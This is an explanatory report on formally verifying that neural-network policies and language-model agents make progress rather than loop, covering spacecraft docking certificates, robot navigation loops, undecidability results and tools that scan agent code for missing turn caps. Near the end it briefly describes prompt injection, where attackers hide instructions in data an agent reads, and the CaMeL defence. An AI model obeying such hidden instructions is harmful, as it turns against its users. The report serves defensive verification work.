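Two related papers report spurious loops with a neural network that steers a spacecraft: *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) and *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Newell and colleagues, 2024). The 12-kilogram craft must reach a square with 0.7-meter sides around another craft. Its state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the network sets a thrust of up to one newton along each axis.

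The certificate study ran 4,000 random docking simulations for each of several networks. Networks with at least 16 neurons in each hidden layer docked in 99 to 100 percent of trials, after 50 to 59 steps on average.

To prove that the craft always docks, the researchers divided the states into grid cells. They used Marabou, a program that checks statements about neural networks, to decide which cells the craft could move between. If the resulting graph has no cycles and no edges that lead off the grid, every run must dock. But the certificate study reports that cycles appear even when the craft always docks and the cells are small. Mandal and colleagues attribute these cycles to states with velocities near zero, where the craft's behavior is hard to predict, especially close to the docking square.

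This is plausible because one second of full thrust moves a resting craft by about four centimeters, so a slow craft tends to stay in its cell. The craft may also accelerate in opposite directions from different slow states in the same cell. The grid then has edges from "drifting left" to "drifting right" and back, even if no single run keeps switching between them.

The companion study describes a grid covering positions up to 10 meters and velocities up to 1.6 meters per second along each axis. Mandal and colleagues ignored self-edges on cells where one velocity component never changes sign, since a craft that keeps moving in one direction must eventually leave the cell. They made the cells around zero velocity very narrow so that the craft would leave them at once. Longer cycles remained, and the researchers kept finding cycles of increasing length as they divided the cells further. Every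 cell also had a path that led off the grid.

The researchers publish one such path. Its first three cells take the craft towards its target, but in the next cell one velocity component has the opposite sign, and from there the path drifts out to the edge of the grid. The cells on this path are about 1.6 meters wide, more than twice the side of the docking square, so it doesn't show that small cells fail too. That claim rests on the studies' general description. The researchers abandoned the grid and looked for a quantity that falls as the craft approaches.

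### Ranking functions and progress monitors

For the agent on the line, x itself is a ranking function. It falls by 0.3 at each step and can't fall below 1 without reaching the goal, so no run can take the self-edges forever.

A model checker can use this information if the abstraction includes a *progress monitor*, a method that Pnueli presents. The modeler picks a quantity that is always a natural number. Here it can be r, the number of whole steps of 0.3 that fit into x. It starts at 33 and falls by one with each move. The monitor adds a state variable that records whether r has just fallen, stayed the same or risen. It also adds a fairness constraint that if r falls infinitely often, it must also rise infinitely often.

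The modeler then merges the states into cells as before, but keeps the monitor's variable. With the original cells of width 1, the monitor records "fallen" for every move outside the goal. A path that stays in the top cell forever has infinitely many falls and no rises, so it is unfair, as is every other infinite path that avoids the goal. AF goal is now true with the coarse cells. The limit of n steps for n cells no longer applies, because its proof assumed no fairness constraints.

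This constraint is safer than assuming that a tool will eventually work. A natural number can't keep falling without ever rising, so the constraint excludes no run of the real agent. But the quantity must be a natural number. When the robot halves its distance to the charging station at each step, that distance falls forever without ever rising or reaching zero. Imposing the constraint on the distance would exclude the robot's only run and lead to the false conclusion that it arrives.

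Pnueli also explains how to choose a repair when the checker returns a lasso. One looks for a real run that follows the lasso once around its cycle:

- If the run returns to exactly the same state, the loop is real.
- If the run gets stuck partway because no real state can make the next move, the abstraction needs more cells. This happens with the agent that moves 0.5 forward and 0.2 back.
- If the run completes the cycle but ends in a different state of the same cell, the loop has turned into a spiral, and the abstraction needs a ranking function. The move from 9.5 to 9.2 is an example.

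When there are infinitely many states, a spiral can be a real counterexample, although Pnueli counts every spiral as a false one. The halving robot's run, for example, is a spiral that goes on forever. A spiral is a reason to look for a ranking function, but there may not be one.

The right quantity may not be obvious. One of Pnueli's programs amounts to an agent that fixes two bugs in each round and may then introduce one. The number of bugs can fall and then rise in every round, so repeating the round forever satisfies the fairness constraint and the false loop remains. The solution is to track the number of bugs, but with 1 added between the two halves of the round. Fixing two bugs then lowers the tracked quantity by 1, and the second half either leaves it unchanged or lowers it again.

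Several monitors can work together. Suppose an agent has a list of tasks, each with an unknown number of subtasks. The number of remaining subtasks rises whenever a new task begins, so it isn't a ranking function for the whole job. Instead, one monitor can track the remaining tasks and another the remaining subtasks. An agent that stayed in one task forever would keep lowering the number of subtasks without ever raising it, and an agent that kept finishing tasks forever would do the same to the number of tasks. Both paths are unfair, so the model checker can exclude them without a formula that combines the two numbers.

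Kesten and Pnueli, in *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, prove that this method is complete, meaning that any temporal property true of a system can be proved using some progress monitor and some finite abstraction. Their temporal logic is linear-time, so the theorem covers AF goal and AG AF progress but not AG EF done. The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the monitor. Pnueli derives it by hand from an existing proof, although he suggests starting with the variables that consistently rise or fall within a loop.

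### Grouping pairs of states

Podelski and Rybalchenko avoid writing ranking functions by hand. Their abstraction groups pairs of states, each with an earlier and a later state from the same run, any number of steps apart. *Transition predicates* define the groups by comparing values in the earlier state with values in the later one.

For the agent on the line, one group is enough. It contains all pairs (x, x′) with

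x ≥ 1 and x′ ≤ x − 0.3.

After one move from outside the goal, the starting position and the current position form such a pair. Further moves only lower x′, so the pair stays in the group. This abstraction's graph also has an edge from the group to itself, but the method checks for a certain kind of infinite sequence rather than for cycles. In such a sequence, each number and the next would form a pair in the group. No such sequence exists, because the numbers would have to fall by at least 0.3 each time without going below 1. Programs can do this check automatically for conditions made of linear inequalities, and a prototype by Podelski and Rybalchenko handled more than 500 simple loops in a couple of milliseconds. Someone still has to supply the predicates.

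With several groups, each may use a different falling quantity, but together the groups must cover all pairs of states on a run, not just neighboring ones. By Ramsey's theorem, an infinite run would then contain infinitely many states of which every pair belongs to the same group. That group's quantity would fall forever, which the check has ruled out. The requirement to cover all pairs matters for the second spacecraft proof below.

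### Certificates for the spacecraft

The certificate study trains a second neural network, V, to serve as the ranking function. V assigns a number to each state. For constants α > β and ε > 0, it must satisfy three conditions:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state, such as one where the craft is moving too fast for its distance from the target.

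V must also have a smallest value, ψ. A run that hasn't reached the goal after t steps has V at most β − tε. Since V can't fall below ψ, the craft docks within (β − ψ)/ε steps. V never rises above β on the way, so the craft never enters an unsafe state.

The fixed amount ε is essential because a function that only falls over time doesn't guarantee that the robot arrives. Control engineers often use such a function, called a Lyapunov function. The halving robot's distance to its charger is one, and it shows only that the robot keeps getting closer.

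Marabou can check these conditions for whole regions of states at once. Each check covers a single step, so errors can't build up along a path as they do on the grid. If Marabou finds a violation, the researchers add nearby states to the training data and retrain V and the policy. This repeats until no violation remains or 12 hours have passed.

Their policy network has two hidden layers of 20 neurons, and V has two of 30. Training V directly rarely worked. Mandal and colleagues therefore fixed its values on goal states and unsafe states in advance, which they call filtering. For larger areas they trained policies in stages, where each new policy only has to bring the craft into the region that the previous certificate covers. These are some of their results, for a craft that starts at rest anywhere in a square around the target:

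| Starting square | Method | Successful trials | Mean time of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 m | unfiltered | 1 of 5 | 3.0 hours |
| 4 × 4 m | unfiltered | 0 of 5 | none |
| 4 × 4 m | filtered | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| 6 × 6 m | filtered | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 8 × 8 m | filtered | 0 of 5 | none |
| 8 × 8 m | filtered, two stages | 5 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| 22 × 22 m | filtered, five stages | 5 of 5 | 7.7 hours |

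The total times for several stages are somewhat low because they include only the fastest trial of each earlier stage. The success counts cover only the last stage, so the count for the largest square leaves out its 6 × 6 meter first stage, which failed in three of five trials.

These proofs establish progress for a neural network in a case where the grid gave no proof. They apply to the policies produced by the training loop, which changes the policy along with V, so the method doesn't verify an existing policy. The original docking problem also starts the craft up to 150 meters away. The proofs give only a loose bound on the number of steps, because the study sets ε to one ten-millionth. Even if V varied by only 1, the bound would allow ten million steps.

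### Distance or speed

The companion study tried a simpler ranking function, the Manhattan distance |x| + |y| to the target. It used k-induction, which here means checking k consecutive steps from every possible state. The distance alone didn't work because the craft sometimes moves away before it turns around. Mandal and colleagues therefore checked a weaker property: after k steps, either the distance or the speed (the sum of the absolute values of the two velocities) has fallen by more than ε.

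With the original network, which had 256 neurons in each of two layers, many regions had counterexamples for every k tried. In one counterexample, the craft moved steadily away from its target for many steps. The replacement was a smaller network that was rewarded for reducing the Manhattan distance and no longer received the craft's overall speed as an input. It steered the craft almost straight to the target from the same starting state.

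For this network, the check succeeded in all 71 regions tested, which covered positions up to 25 meters and velocities up to 0.2 meters per second along each axis. The necessary k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. The median region took 1.8 seconds to check and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest to check.

The result means that the craft can't move away forever, because its speed would have to fall below zero. It doesn't mean that the craft docks. As far as the property is concerned, the craft could alternate between these two situations:

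- distance 10.0, speed 0.1
- distance 9.9, speed 0.2

Going from the first state to the second lowers the distance, and going back lowers the speed, so every step makes progress on one of the two quantities. But after two steps the system is back in the first state. This is why Podelski and Rybalchenko require the groups to cover pairs of states any number of steps apart.

Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that their property isn't enough. They leave to future work a second property, which requires the craft to be at least ε closer within some number of steps once it starts to get closer. As written, the formula for this second property also allows the alternation above. From 10.0 the craft does get closer, and from 9.9 it moves away, so the formula requires nothing. The check also doesn't show that the craft stays within the region checked. A single quantity that falls at every step, such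 as V, avoids both problems.

### Loops that the model leaves out

If a model lacks a transition that the agent can take, AF goal may be true of the model but false of the agent, which can lead someone to trust an agent that stalls. A spurious loop wastes time but can't cause this mistake. An over-approximation includes all of the agent's transitions by definition, so none can be missing, but many practical models aren't over-approximations.

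**Sampled transitions.** A common shortcut is to run the agent many times and draw an edge for each move observed. Suppose 1 percent of the moves from an error lead into a settings menu that the agent can't leave. A sample of 100 moves from the error misses this edge with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and a sample of 300 misses it with probability of about 0.05. In the tool example, an edge this rare trapped about 8 percent of runs. Sampling may also miss a stuck state that no test run visited.

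A sampled graph can also show false loops. Each observed edge is real for at least one state in its cell, but one edge may end at a different state from the one where the next edge starts. So neither the presence nor the absence of a cycle in the graph proves whether the agent can stall.

Leaving the agent's memory out of the model can create a false loop, as with the agent that gives up after its third failure. It can also hide a real one. Suppose an agent retries after its first two errors and opens the menu after the third. If the modeler always queries the policy with an empty memory, it returns "retry" after every error, so the menu never appears in the model and AG EF done is true there. An over-approximation must include the actions the policy takes for every memory it could have at that point.

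Neural networks are hard to analyze, so one can train a simpler policy to imitate the network and check the simpler policy instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) do this with decision trees in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their algorithm, VIPER, repeatedly runs the current tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree visits, and trains a new tree on all the data collected so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm.

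One test was a toy version of Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen must keep a ball in play. The network survived the full 250 steps in each of 50 test games, and a tree with 31 nodes also played perfectly. Bastani and colleagues then tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean that the tree never loses. The solver found a counterexample in which the paddle swings back and forth without catching a ball that started close to an edge of the screen. Either adding a node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem, and the proof took less than five seconds in each case.

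The network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues note that they can't tell whether it has others. Neither a fault in the tree nor a proof about the tree carries over to the network, so they treat the tree, rather than the network, as the policy to be used.

Two policies can agree closely and still differ in whether they loop, because one different action can be enough to create a loop. Suppose a corridor has 1,000 tiles, with the goal at the right end. A tree moves right on every tile, and the network does the same except on tile 500, where it moves left. They agree on 99.9 percent of the tiles, but the tree always reaches the goal, while the network, once it reaches tile 500, alternates between tiles 499 and 500 forever. Bastani and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the imitation can perform, but the bound concerns total reward over a fixed number of steps and doesn't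 exclude such a loop.

A high reward doesn't prove progress either. In another test, a policy had to balance a pole on a cart. Both the network and the tree earned a perfect score, which only required that the pole not fall too far, but neither reliably brought the system to rest with the pole upright. A tree trained to imitate a different controller did, and Bastani and colleagues verified this with a Lyapunov function for starting states close to upright.

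The model can also miss real loops if its description of the environment leaves out permanent faults. The spacecraft proofs assume that the thrusters always respond as the equations predict, so they don't apply to a craft with a stuck thruster. For the unreliable tool, the usual fairness constraint excludes every run in which the service goes down permanently while the agent keeps retrying.

It is better to put the permanent fault into the model. This takes two new states, "query while down" and "error while down", which lead only to each other, and a new transition from "error" to "query while down". The fairness constraint should then apply only to queries sent while the service works. A run that enters the new pair contains finitely many such queries, so it is fair, and both AF done and AG EF done are false. The agent can't repair the service, so no policy could make these formulas true.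 But an agent that gives up after the third failure still satisfies AF(done ∨ gave up), without any assumption about the service.

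## What has been proved about loops and progress in neural-network policies?

No algorithm can decide, for every neural-network agent, whether it eventually reaches its goal. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for formulas of the form AF α, where α is a linear inequality on the state, such as "height > 100". The states are lists of real numbers, and the policies are ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, x). The result holds even with a deterministic environment and a single starting state, so branching isn't the cause of the undecidability. Researchers have still proved such properties for particular agents, mostly ones with very small networks.

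### Why there is no general method

The proof uses Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it ever halts. Akintunde and colleagues turn any Turing machine into an agent that reaches a state labeled "accept" exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided AF accept for all agents could therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, so no such algorithm exists.

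The agent's state records the machine's internal state, the symbol under its head, and one real number for the tape on each side. For example, the machine's three symbols could be the decimal digits 1, 3 and 5. If the tape to the right reads 3, 5, 1, it is stored as 0.351. Multiplying by 10 gives 3.51. The whole part, 3, is the next symbol, and the remainder, 0.51, is the rest of the tape. To write a symbol, the agent adds its digit to the stored number and divides the sum by 10.

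Hosseini and colleagues correctly object that the journal version of this proof builds the whole-part function out of ReLUs. That function jumps at every whole number, but a finite combination of ReLUs is continuous. The theorem still holds because, with the digits 1, 3 and 5, the scaled number always lies between 1 and 1.56, 3 and 3.56, or 5 and 5.56, and a continuous function only needs to be right on these three ranges. Hosseini and colleagues also prove undecidability for agents with memory, using earlier results that recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine. Their proof also works for agents without memory if the environment stores the hidden state and returns it at the next step.

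If there is one starting state and each state has finitely many successors, a program can eventually confirm every true AF α by checking whether all paths reach a state where α holds within k steps, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Some k must work when AF α is true, because a finitely branching tree with arbitrarily long paths that avoid α also has an infinite one. However, no program can recognize every agent that never reaches such a state.

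The proof also needs numbers of unlimited precision, since the tape can grow without limit. A real computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the system has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle. But even two 64-bit numbers allow 2¹²⁸ combinations, far too many for a graph search.

### Formulas with a step limit

Akintunde and colleagues make the problem decidable by bounding every temporal operator. In their bounded CTL, AXᵏ φ means that φ holds after exactly k steps on all paths, and EXᵏ φ means the same for some path. "On all paths, the goal is reached within two steps" becomes

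goal ∨ AX(goal ∨ AX goal).

Without the nesting, the formula would be goal ∨ AX goal ∨ AX² goal, which would require all paths to be at the goal after the same number of steps.

To check such a formula, they translate its negation into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron computes y = max(0, x) and x lies between l and u. With a variable δ that is either 0 or 1, the constraints are

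y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uδ, y ≤ x − l(1 − δ).

The constraints force y = x if δ = 1 and y = 0 if δ = 0. Each step of the run needs its own copy of the network and the environment, linked so that the output state of one copy is the input state of the next. Any solution the solver finds describes a run that violates the formula. If no solution exists, the formula is true for all starting states, even if there are infinitely many.

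The general problem is PSPACE-hard. It is in coNEXPTIME, so every false formula has a certificate that shows it is false and can be checked in exponential time. Bounded safety is easier (coNP-complete) because a starting state and one short path are enough to show a violation.

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot once per second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The system consists of nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The previous advice determines which network is used, so the state includes that advice. The pilot may respond with one of three accelerations each second, so six seconds produce 3⁶ = 729 branches.

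In the test, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one, descending towards it. The formula requires a vertical distance of more than 100 feet after exactly k seconds. At the fastest initial descent, the aircraft can be too close at four of the six moments checked, but at the slowest it is always far enough away. Solving a separate program for each branch, eight at a time, took 9 to 13 minutes for k = 6. A single program for all branches didn't finish within two hours.

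These results don't cover the seventh second. This limit matters less for goals that an agent has to reach only once, since a proof that the agent arrives within k steps also proves AF goal. But if the check fails, the agent may be either slow or stuck. A bounded check from the starting states also can't prove AG AF progress, because the agent could make progress for k steps and then stop.

### Ruling out k bad states in a row

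A proof of AG AF progress has to cover every later moment as well. One way to do this is to let the k steps begin in any state at all. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, do so with a tool called whiRL 2.0. If T is the transition relation and G marks the good states, their query is whether there are states x₁, …, xₖ with

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ).

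If no such states exist, no run can contain k bad states in a row, so every run visits good states infinitely often. The spacecraft researchers used this method, called k-induction, for distance and speed. It also bounds the delay, since at most k − 1 bad states can separate one good state from the next. It therefore can't succeed for an agent whose waits are always finite but have no common limit, such as one that retries a fair but unreliable tool. If the query has a solution, the result may be inconclusive, because the sequence may start in a state the agent never reaches. The verification tool then increases k and also searches for violations from the initial states.

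The main example is Aurora, a neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its 30 inputs are three statistics on delays and losses, recorded after each of its last ten decisions. It has one hidden layer of 48 neurons. A positive output increases the sending rate, and a negative output decreases it. Consecutive states share nine of their ten sets of statistics, which reduces the number of sequences the solver has to check.

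Amir and colleagues proved two properties:

- If conditions remain excellent, Aurora keeps raising its rate again and again. The proof succeeded with k = 2 in a few seconds, so at least one of any two consecutive decisions is an increase.
- If conditions remain poor, Aurora keeps lowering its rate again and again. This needed k = 5 and about four and a half hours.

The formal definition of "poor" is narrower than the word suggests, because it covers only networks where data leaves the sender at least twice as fast as it arrives and delays are close to their minimum. Such a network drops excess data at once instead of holding it in long queues.

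Frequent increases also don't guarantee that the rate rises overall. Aurora could satisfy the first property by alternately raising and lowering its rate, like the agent that applies and reverts the same fix. An earlier study had found that Aurora lowers its rate on some inputs with excellent conditions. Amir and colleagues could bound the size of a single such decrease, but proving that the rate grows would require a quantity that measures the net change over several decisions.

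Their tool can also drop inputs the user considers irrelevant by letting them take any value. This is an over-approximation, so the tool returns to the original query if a counterexample turns out to be false. They applied this to DeepRM, a network that assigns processors and memory to waiting jobs. They left all 20 inputs about free resources open and proved within seconds that DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting whenever all jobs in the queue are identical. In that case, waiting is never its most probable action, even if nothing is free. Whether that leads to a harmful loop depends on what happens to a job that can't start.

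### Robots that turn back and forth

The clearest evidence that trained policies can get stuck comes from *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022). Amir, Corsi and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons to steer a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 3, to a target without a map. The robot has seven distance sensors, set 30 degrees apart, and receives the distance and direction of the target. At each step it moves forward or turns 30 degrees left or right on the spot.

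The researchers used three training algorithms (DDQN, Reinforce and PPO) and kept 260 policies from each, all with success rates of at least 96 percent in training. They then searched for loops in which the robot only turns. These loops are easier to encode because a 30-degree turn moves each reading to the neighboring sensor and adds only one new reading. After a left turn and a right turn, the robot has the same inputs as before. The policy is deterministic and has no memory, so it must repeat both turns forever.

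| Training algorithm | Policies that can alternate forever | Policies proved not to |
|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 0 |
| Reinforce | 145 | 115 |
| PPO | 214 | 45 |

Altogether, 619 of the 780 policies, or 79 percent, have such a loop. The query failed for one PPO policy. Each result is a lasso with a concrete arrangement of obstacles and a target, and the queries exclude arrangements where the robot is blocked on all sides. Amir and colleagues also reproduced flawed behavior on a physical robot. In one simulated example, adding an obstacle to the robot's left broke the loop, and the robot went on to the target.

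The high success rates are consistent with these findings, because a success rate depends on how often the robot fails in the training arenas, while the solver has to find only one bad arrangement, however rare. The table therefore doesn't show how often a robot would get stuck in practice, and a policy with a loop may still be more useful than one without.

Full circles were harder to check, because the robot must turn in the same direction 12 times before its inputs recur. Of 1,560 such queries, 293 found a loop, 816 ruled one out, and 451 gave no answer, nearly all because they reached the 12-hour limit. More training didn't reliably remove the loops. The researchers saved five versions of each training run and counted the cases where a later version could circle forever although an earlier one couldn't. They found 21 for DDQN, 10 for Reinforce and one for PPO.

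Only two policies, both trained with PPO, passed all the loop checks and three collision checks. Neither has been proved to reach the target. Without a map, Amir and colleagues couldn't encode what the robot would see after moving forward, so they checked only for loops without forward moves. A robot that drives around the same obstacle forever would therefore pass the loop checks.

### Policies with memory

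For a recurrent network, a lasso must return to the same environment state x and the same hidden state h. Hosseini and colleagues combine three methods for such agents, and these divide the work on "the agent eventually reaches the goal" as follows:

| Method | Can prove it | Can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolling k steps | if every run arrives within k steps | no |
| Lasso search | no | if some run returns to the same x and h without arriving |
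| Invariants | no | if no state in the invariant set is a goal |

Invariants are mainly used to prove safety, but an invariant that no goal state satisfies also proves that the agent never reaches a goal. This works even when h never repeats, as with an agent that counts its failures without limit.

The lasso search as printed can report a lasso where none exists. For each number of steps, it computes the set of states the agent can reach without having reached the goal, and it reports a lasso as soon as two of these sets overlap. But the overlap may come from different runs. Take the agent that moves 0.3 towards its goal at each step, and let it start anywhere from 1 to 10. It can be at position 5 at the start, and also after one step if it started at 5.3. The sets overlap, but no run ever returns to the same position. A correct search has to require that a *single* run visits the same state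 twice, which is how Hosseini and colleagues define a lasso in their text. An additional equation between two steps of the same mixed-integer program can express this requirement.

They tested the method on a pendulum that must swing up to a nearly vertical position from an uncertain start, using four degrees of precision and searching up to 20 steps ahead. Each check took between 36 minutes and almost two hours for a network with one recurrent layer of 20 neurons. For a network with two layers of 10, only the check for the least demanding target finished, after 2.4 hours, and the other three exceeded the 10,000-second limit. A smaller network with 10 neurons was quicker to check but performed worst.

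Safety was easier to prove or disprove for some policies. The cart-pole task requires a cart to keep a pole upright within a given angle and stay near the center of its track. For a network with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, Hosseini and colleagues proved in 5 to 12 seconds that it does so forever, for all four angles tested. They showed in less than three seconds that a network with a single layer of 16 failed for every angle. For a network with a single layer of 32, they found an invariant for the strictest angle in 41 seconds, but the search timed out for two of the three looser angles. The invariant also proves safety for those angles, since a pole that stays within the strictest angle stays within the looser ones. The number of neurons alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a policy is to check.

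Hosseini and colleagues also checked bounded versions of recurrence for teams of two and four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight neurons. One formula requires an agent to keep returning to a landmark, and the other requires it to reach one and stay. Each "always" and "eventually" is limited to t steps. The researchers report that only the requirement to stay was satisfied. This can't be right for the formulas as printed, because an agent that stays for t steps is at the landmark at some point during every period in which it has to return, so it meets both requirements. The labels may have been switched. Either way, the running times grew almost exponentially with t, which went no higher than 9.

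### Networks that see only cells

All these methods put the whole network into the query. Another option is to choose the cells of a finite abstraction before training and give the network only the current cell, both in training and in use. The policy then takes the same action everywhere in a cell, so a checker can run the network once per cell without analyzing the network's internals.

This makes the policy exact on the abstraction, but the environment may not be. For example, the agent that always moves 0.3 towards its goal takes the same action everywhere, but cells of width 1 still produce false loops. For the finite model to be exact, the cells must also form a bisimulation.

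Coarse cells can create real loops too. Suppose an agent on a line moves in steps of 1 and has to stop between 5 and 5.5. If it knows only whether the goal is to its left or right, then once it reaches 4.7 it moves back and forth between 4.7 and 5.7 forever. An agent that saw its exact position could take a detour or a shorter step, if its actions allowed one.

Policies that act at random raise a further problem, because the probability of an action can differ between states in the same cell. An abstraction can then give a range for each transition instead of a single number. In the six-state tool example, suppose each query succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent enters the menu after an error with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. The equation for the probability of finishing gives

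0.1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.9) ≈ 0.53 and 0.1/(1 − 0.9 · 0.7) ≈ 0.27

at the two ends of the range. The agent therefore finishes with a probability between 0.27 and 0.53, however the menu probability varies within its range.

False loops can still appear when the range of possible transition probabilities includes zero. For the agent that moves in steps of 0.3, the probability of leaving a cell of width 1 at the next step is 0 from some positions and 1 from others, so the range is 0 to 1. An analysis that assumes the worst value at every step must allow for the agent staying in the cell forever. The probability of arrival it can guarantee is therefore 0, although the agent always arrives. If every state in a cell has at least some fixed positive probability of moving to a cell closer to the goal, and there are finitely many cells, then the agent is guaranteed to arrive with probability one, by the same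 argument as for finite Markov chains.

### How large the verified policies are

Most of these methods copy the network once for each step, so the number of neurons in a query is the size of the network times the number of steps. The following figures are for the longest checks described above, plus one on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing in wind, where Hosseini and colleagues checked the craft's angle after exactly ten steps:

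| Policy | Hidden neurons per step | Steps | Neurons in the query | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 48 | 5 | 240 | 4.5 hours |
| Turtlebot, full circle | 32 | 12 | 384 | usually hours, often no answer in 12 |
| Pendulum, one layer | 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.6 to 1.9 hours |
| VerticalCAS | 100 | 6 | 600 | 9 to 13 minutes |
| Lunar Lander | 64 | 10 | 640 | 7 to 9 minutes |

The largest queries here were among the fastest. A likely reason is that the VerticalCAS and Lunar Lander checks start from limited sets of states, whereas the Aurora and Turtlebot queries allow almost any sensor reading or network statistic. If a neuron's input can only be positive, or only negative, the solver doesn't need to consider both cases. Hosseini and colleagues compute the range of each input in advance, which cut the time for ten steps of Lunar Lander from 23–37 minutes to the times in the table. A proof that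 progress continues forever usually must cover many more states, so it gains less from computing these ranges.

All these networks are tiny. Assuming their layers are fully connected, Aurora's has 1,537 weights and biases and the Turtlebot's has 483. Amir and colleagues wrote that the verification tools available in 2021 could not handle industrial networks with millions of parameters. They also chose systems with few meaningful inputs, because it is much harder to specify which camera images should count as "excellent conditions". The spacecraft proofs used a ranking function, which avoids copying the network for each step, but the policy had only 40 hidden neurons.

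## Can the same checks be applied to language-model agents?

A language model has billions of parameters, far too many for the methods that worked on networks with a few dozen neurons. Researchers therefore analyze only the ordinary program around the model and assume that the model may make any choice the program allows.

In the usual design, the program sends the language model a transcript of everything that has happened so far. The language model either requests a tool call or gives its final answer. After a tool call, the program adds the result to the transcript and asks again. As a finite graph, this is:

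- model → tool, or model → done
- tool → model
- done → done

AF done is false because the graph has a cycle between "model" and "tool". AG EF done is true because the language model could always give its answer next. The graph is the same for every language model, so one that searches once and then answers gets the same two results as one that repeats the same search forever.

Neither verdict necessarily holds for the agent itself. The graph over-approximates the agent's behavior, so the endless cycle may be one the agent can't actually follow, and a language model that is stuck may never take the edge to "done". A more informative check needs a graph with more structure, such as a limit on how many times the cycle can repeat or a plan that fixes the order of the tool calls.

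### What a cap on turns proves

The simplest limit is a cap on the number of turns. Suppose the program around the four-state tool agent stops it after three failed queries. The states now include the number of the attempt, and the third error leads to a new state, "cut off", which leads only to itself. Let the label "halted" be true at "done" and "cut off". At "start", the cap changes two of these four formulas:

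| Formula | No cap | Cap of three queries |
|---|---|---|
| AF halted | false | true |
| AF done | false | false |
| EF done | true | true |
| AG EF done | true | false |

AF halted is now true whatever the language model does, because the program enforces the cap. AF done is still false because all three queries may fail. AG EF done has become false because a cut-off agent can't recover. Checking for recovery is therefore better done before adding the cap, since afterwards every agent that can reach the cap fails the check.

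The cap also has to count all steps, not just queries. In the six-state version, an agent that enters the settings menu sends no more queries, so a cap on queries never stops it and AF halted is false. A cap on all steps does stop it, but AF halted is then true whether or not the agent usually finishes. With the probabilities used earlier and a cap of 40 steps, the four-state agent finishes in about 88 percent of runs and the six-state agent in about 36 percent.

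### Searching source code for missing caps

The popular agent frameworks LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK all offer such caps, but *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers sometimes leave them out, disable them or put them in the wrong place. The paper's tool, IAL-Scan, searches source code for "infinite agentic loops", which are cycles in which a program can keep making costly calls, or keep enlarging its stored state, with no effective limit on the repetitions.

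Despite the name, such a loop need not run forever. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, a program keeps calling a language model as long as the model requests web searches. The loop ends when the requests stop, but Hou and colleagues don't count this as a limit because it depends on the model's output. In this report's terms, they look for programs where `AF halted` fails if the model can return any output.

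IAL-Scan works in four steps:

1. It translates code written for any of eight frameworks into a common graph. The graph includes steps that the framework performs out of sight, such as passing control from one agent to another.
2. It finds the strongly connected components, as a model checker does for EG, and keeps those that an agent can reach and that contain costly calls or growing state.
3. It checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. Suppose one agent writes drafts and another sends them back for revision. A limit of ten turns per draft doesn't limit the number of drafts.
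4. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and discards those that appear harmless.

The researchers ran the tool on 6,549 agent projects from GitHub. The graph analysis produced 340 candidates, and the language model reduced these to 74 reports. After reading the code, the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. The most common patterns were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). For example, when an assistant published by NVIDIA gets an empty answer from its model, it adds "Respond with a real output" to the transcript and asks again, with no limit on the number of retries.

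A case counted as "confirmed" if the reviewers found no effective limit in the code, whether or not they had seen an agent run forever. The 92 percent precision doesn't account for missed loops. Hou and colleagues found seven when they examined the reports of two simpler methods, and there may be more. The results of the last step also vary between runs. Two repetitions with the same candidates and language model kept only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed cases.

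The 47 projects are less than 1 percent of the total, but this isn't an estimate of how many agents get stuck, because Hou and colleagues exclude "purely semantic no-progress behavior", which isn't visible in the code. For example, an agent with a cap of 50 turns passes the check even if it spends all 50 on the same failed search.

### Checking a plan before it runs

Some agents commit to a plan in advance, which gives a model checker more to analyze. CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, does this to protect agents from prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the data an agent reads. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short Python program that determines the tool calls. A second language model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools.

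CaMeL checks each tool call just before it happens, so it can't easily enforce a rule about what must happen later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it runs. It translates the plan, which is a Python program, into a finite transition system in which each tool call is a state, and passes this system to the model checker nuXmv. The translation replaces the conditions of if-statements and loops with free choices. History variables record which tools the plan has already called. If a formula fails, CaMeLoT describes the counterexample to the language model, which revises the plan, and the check starts again.

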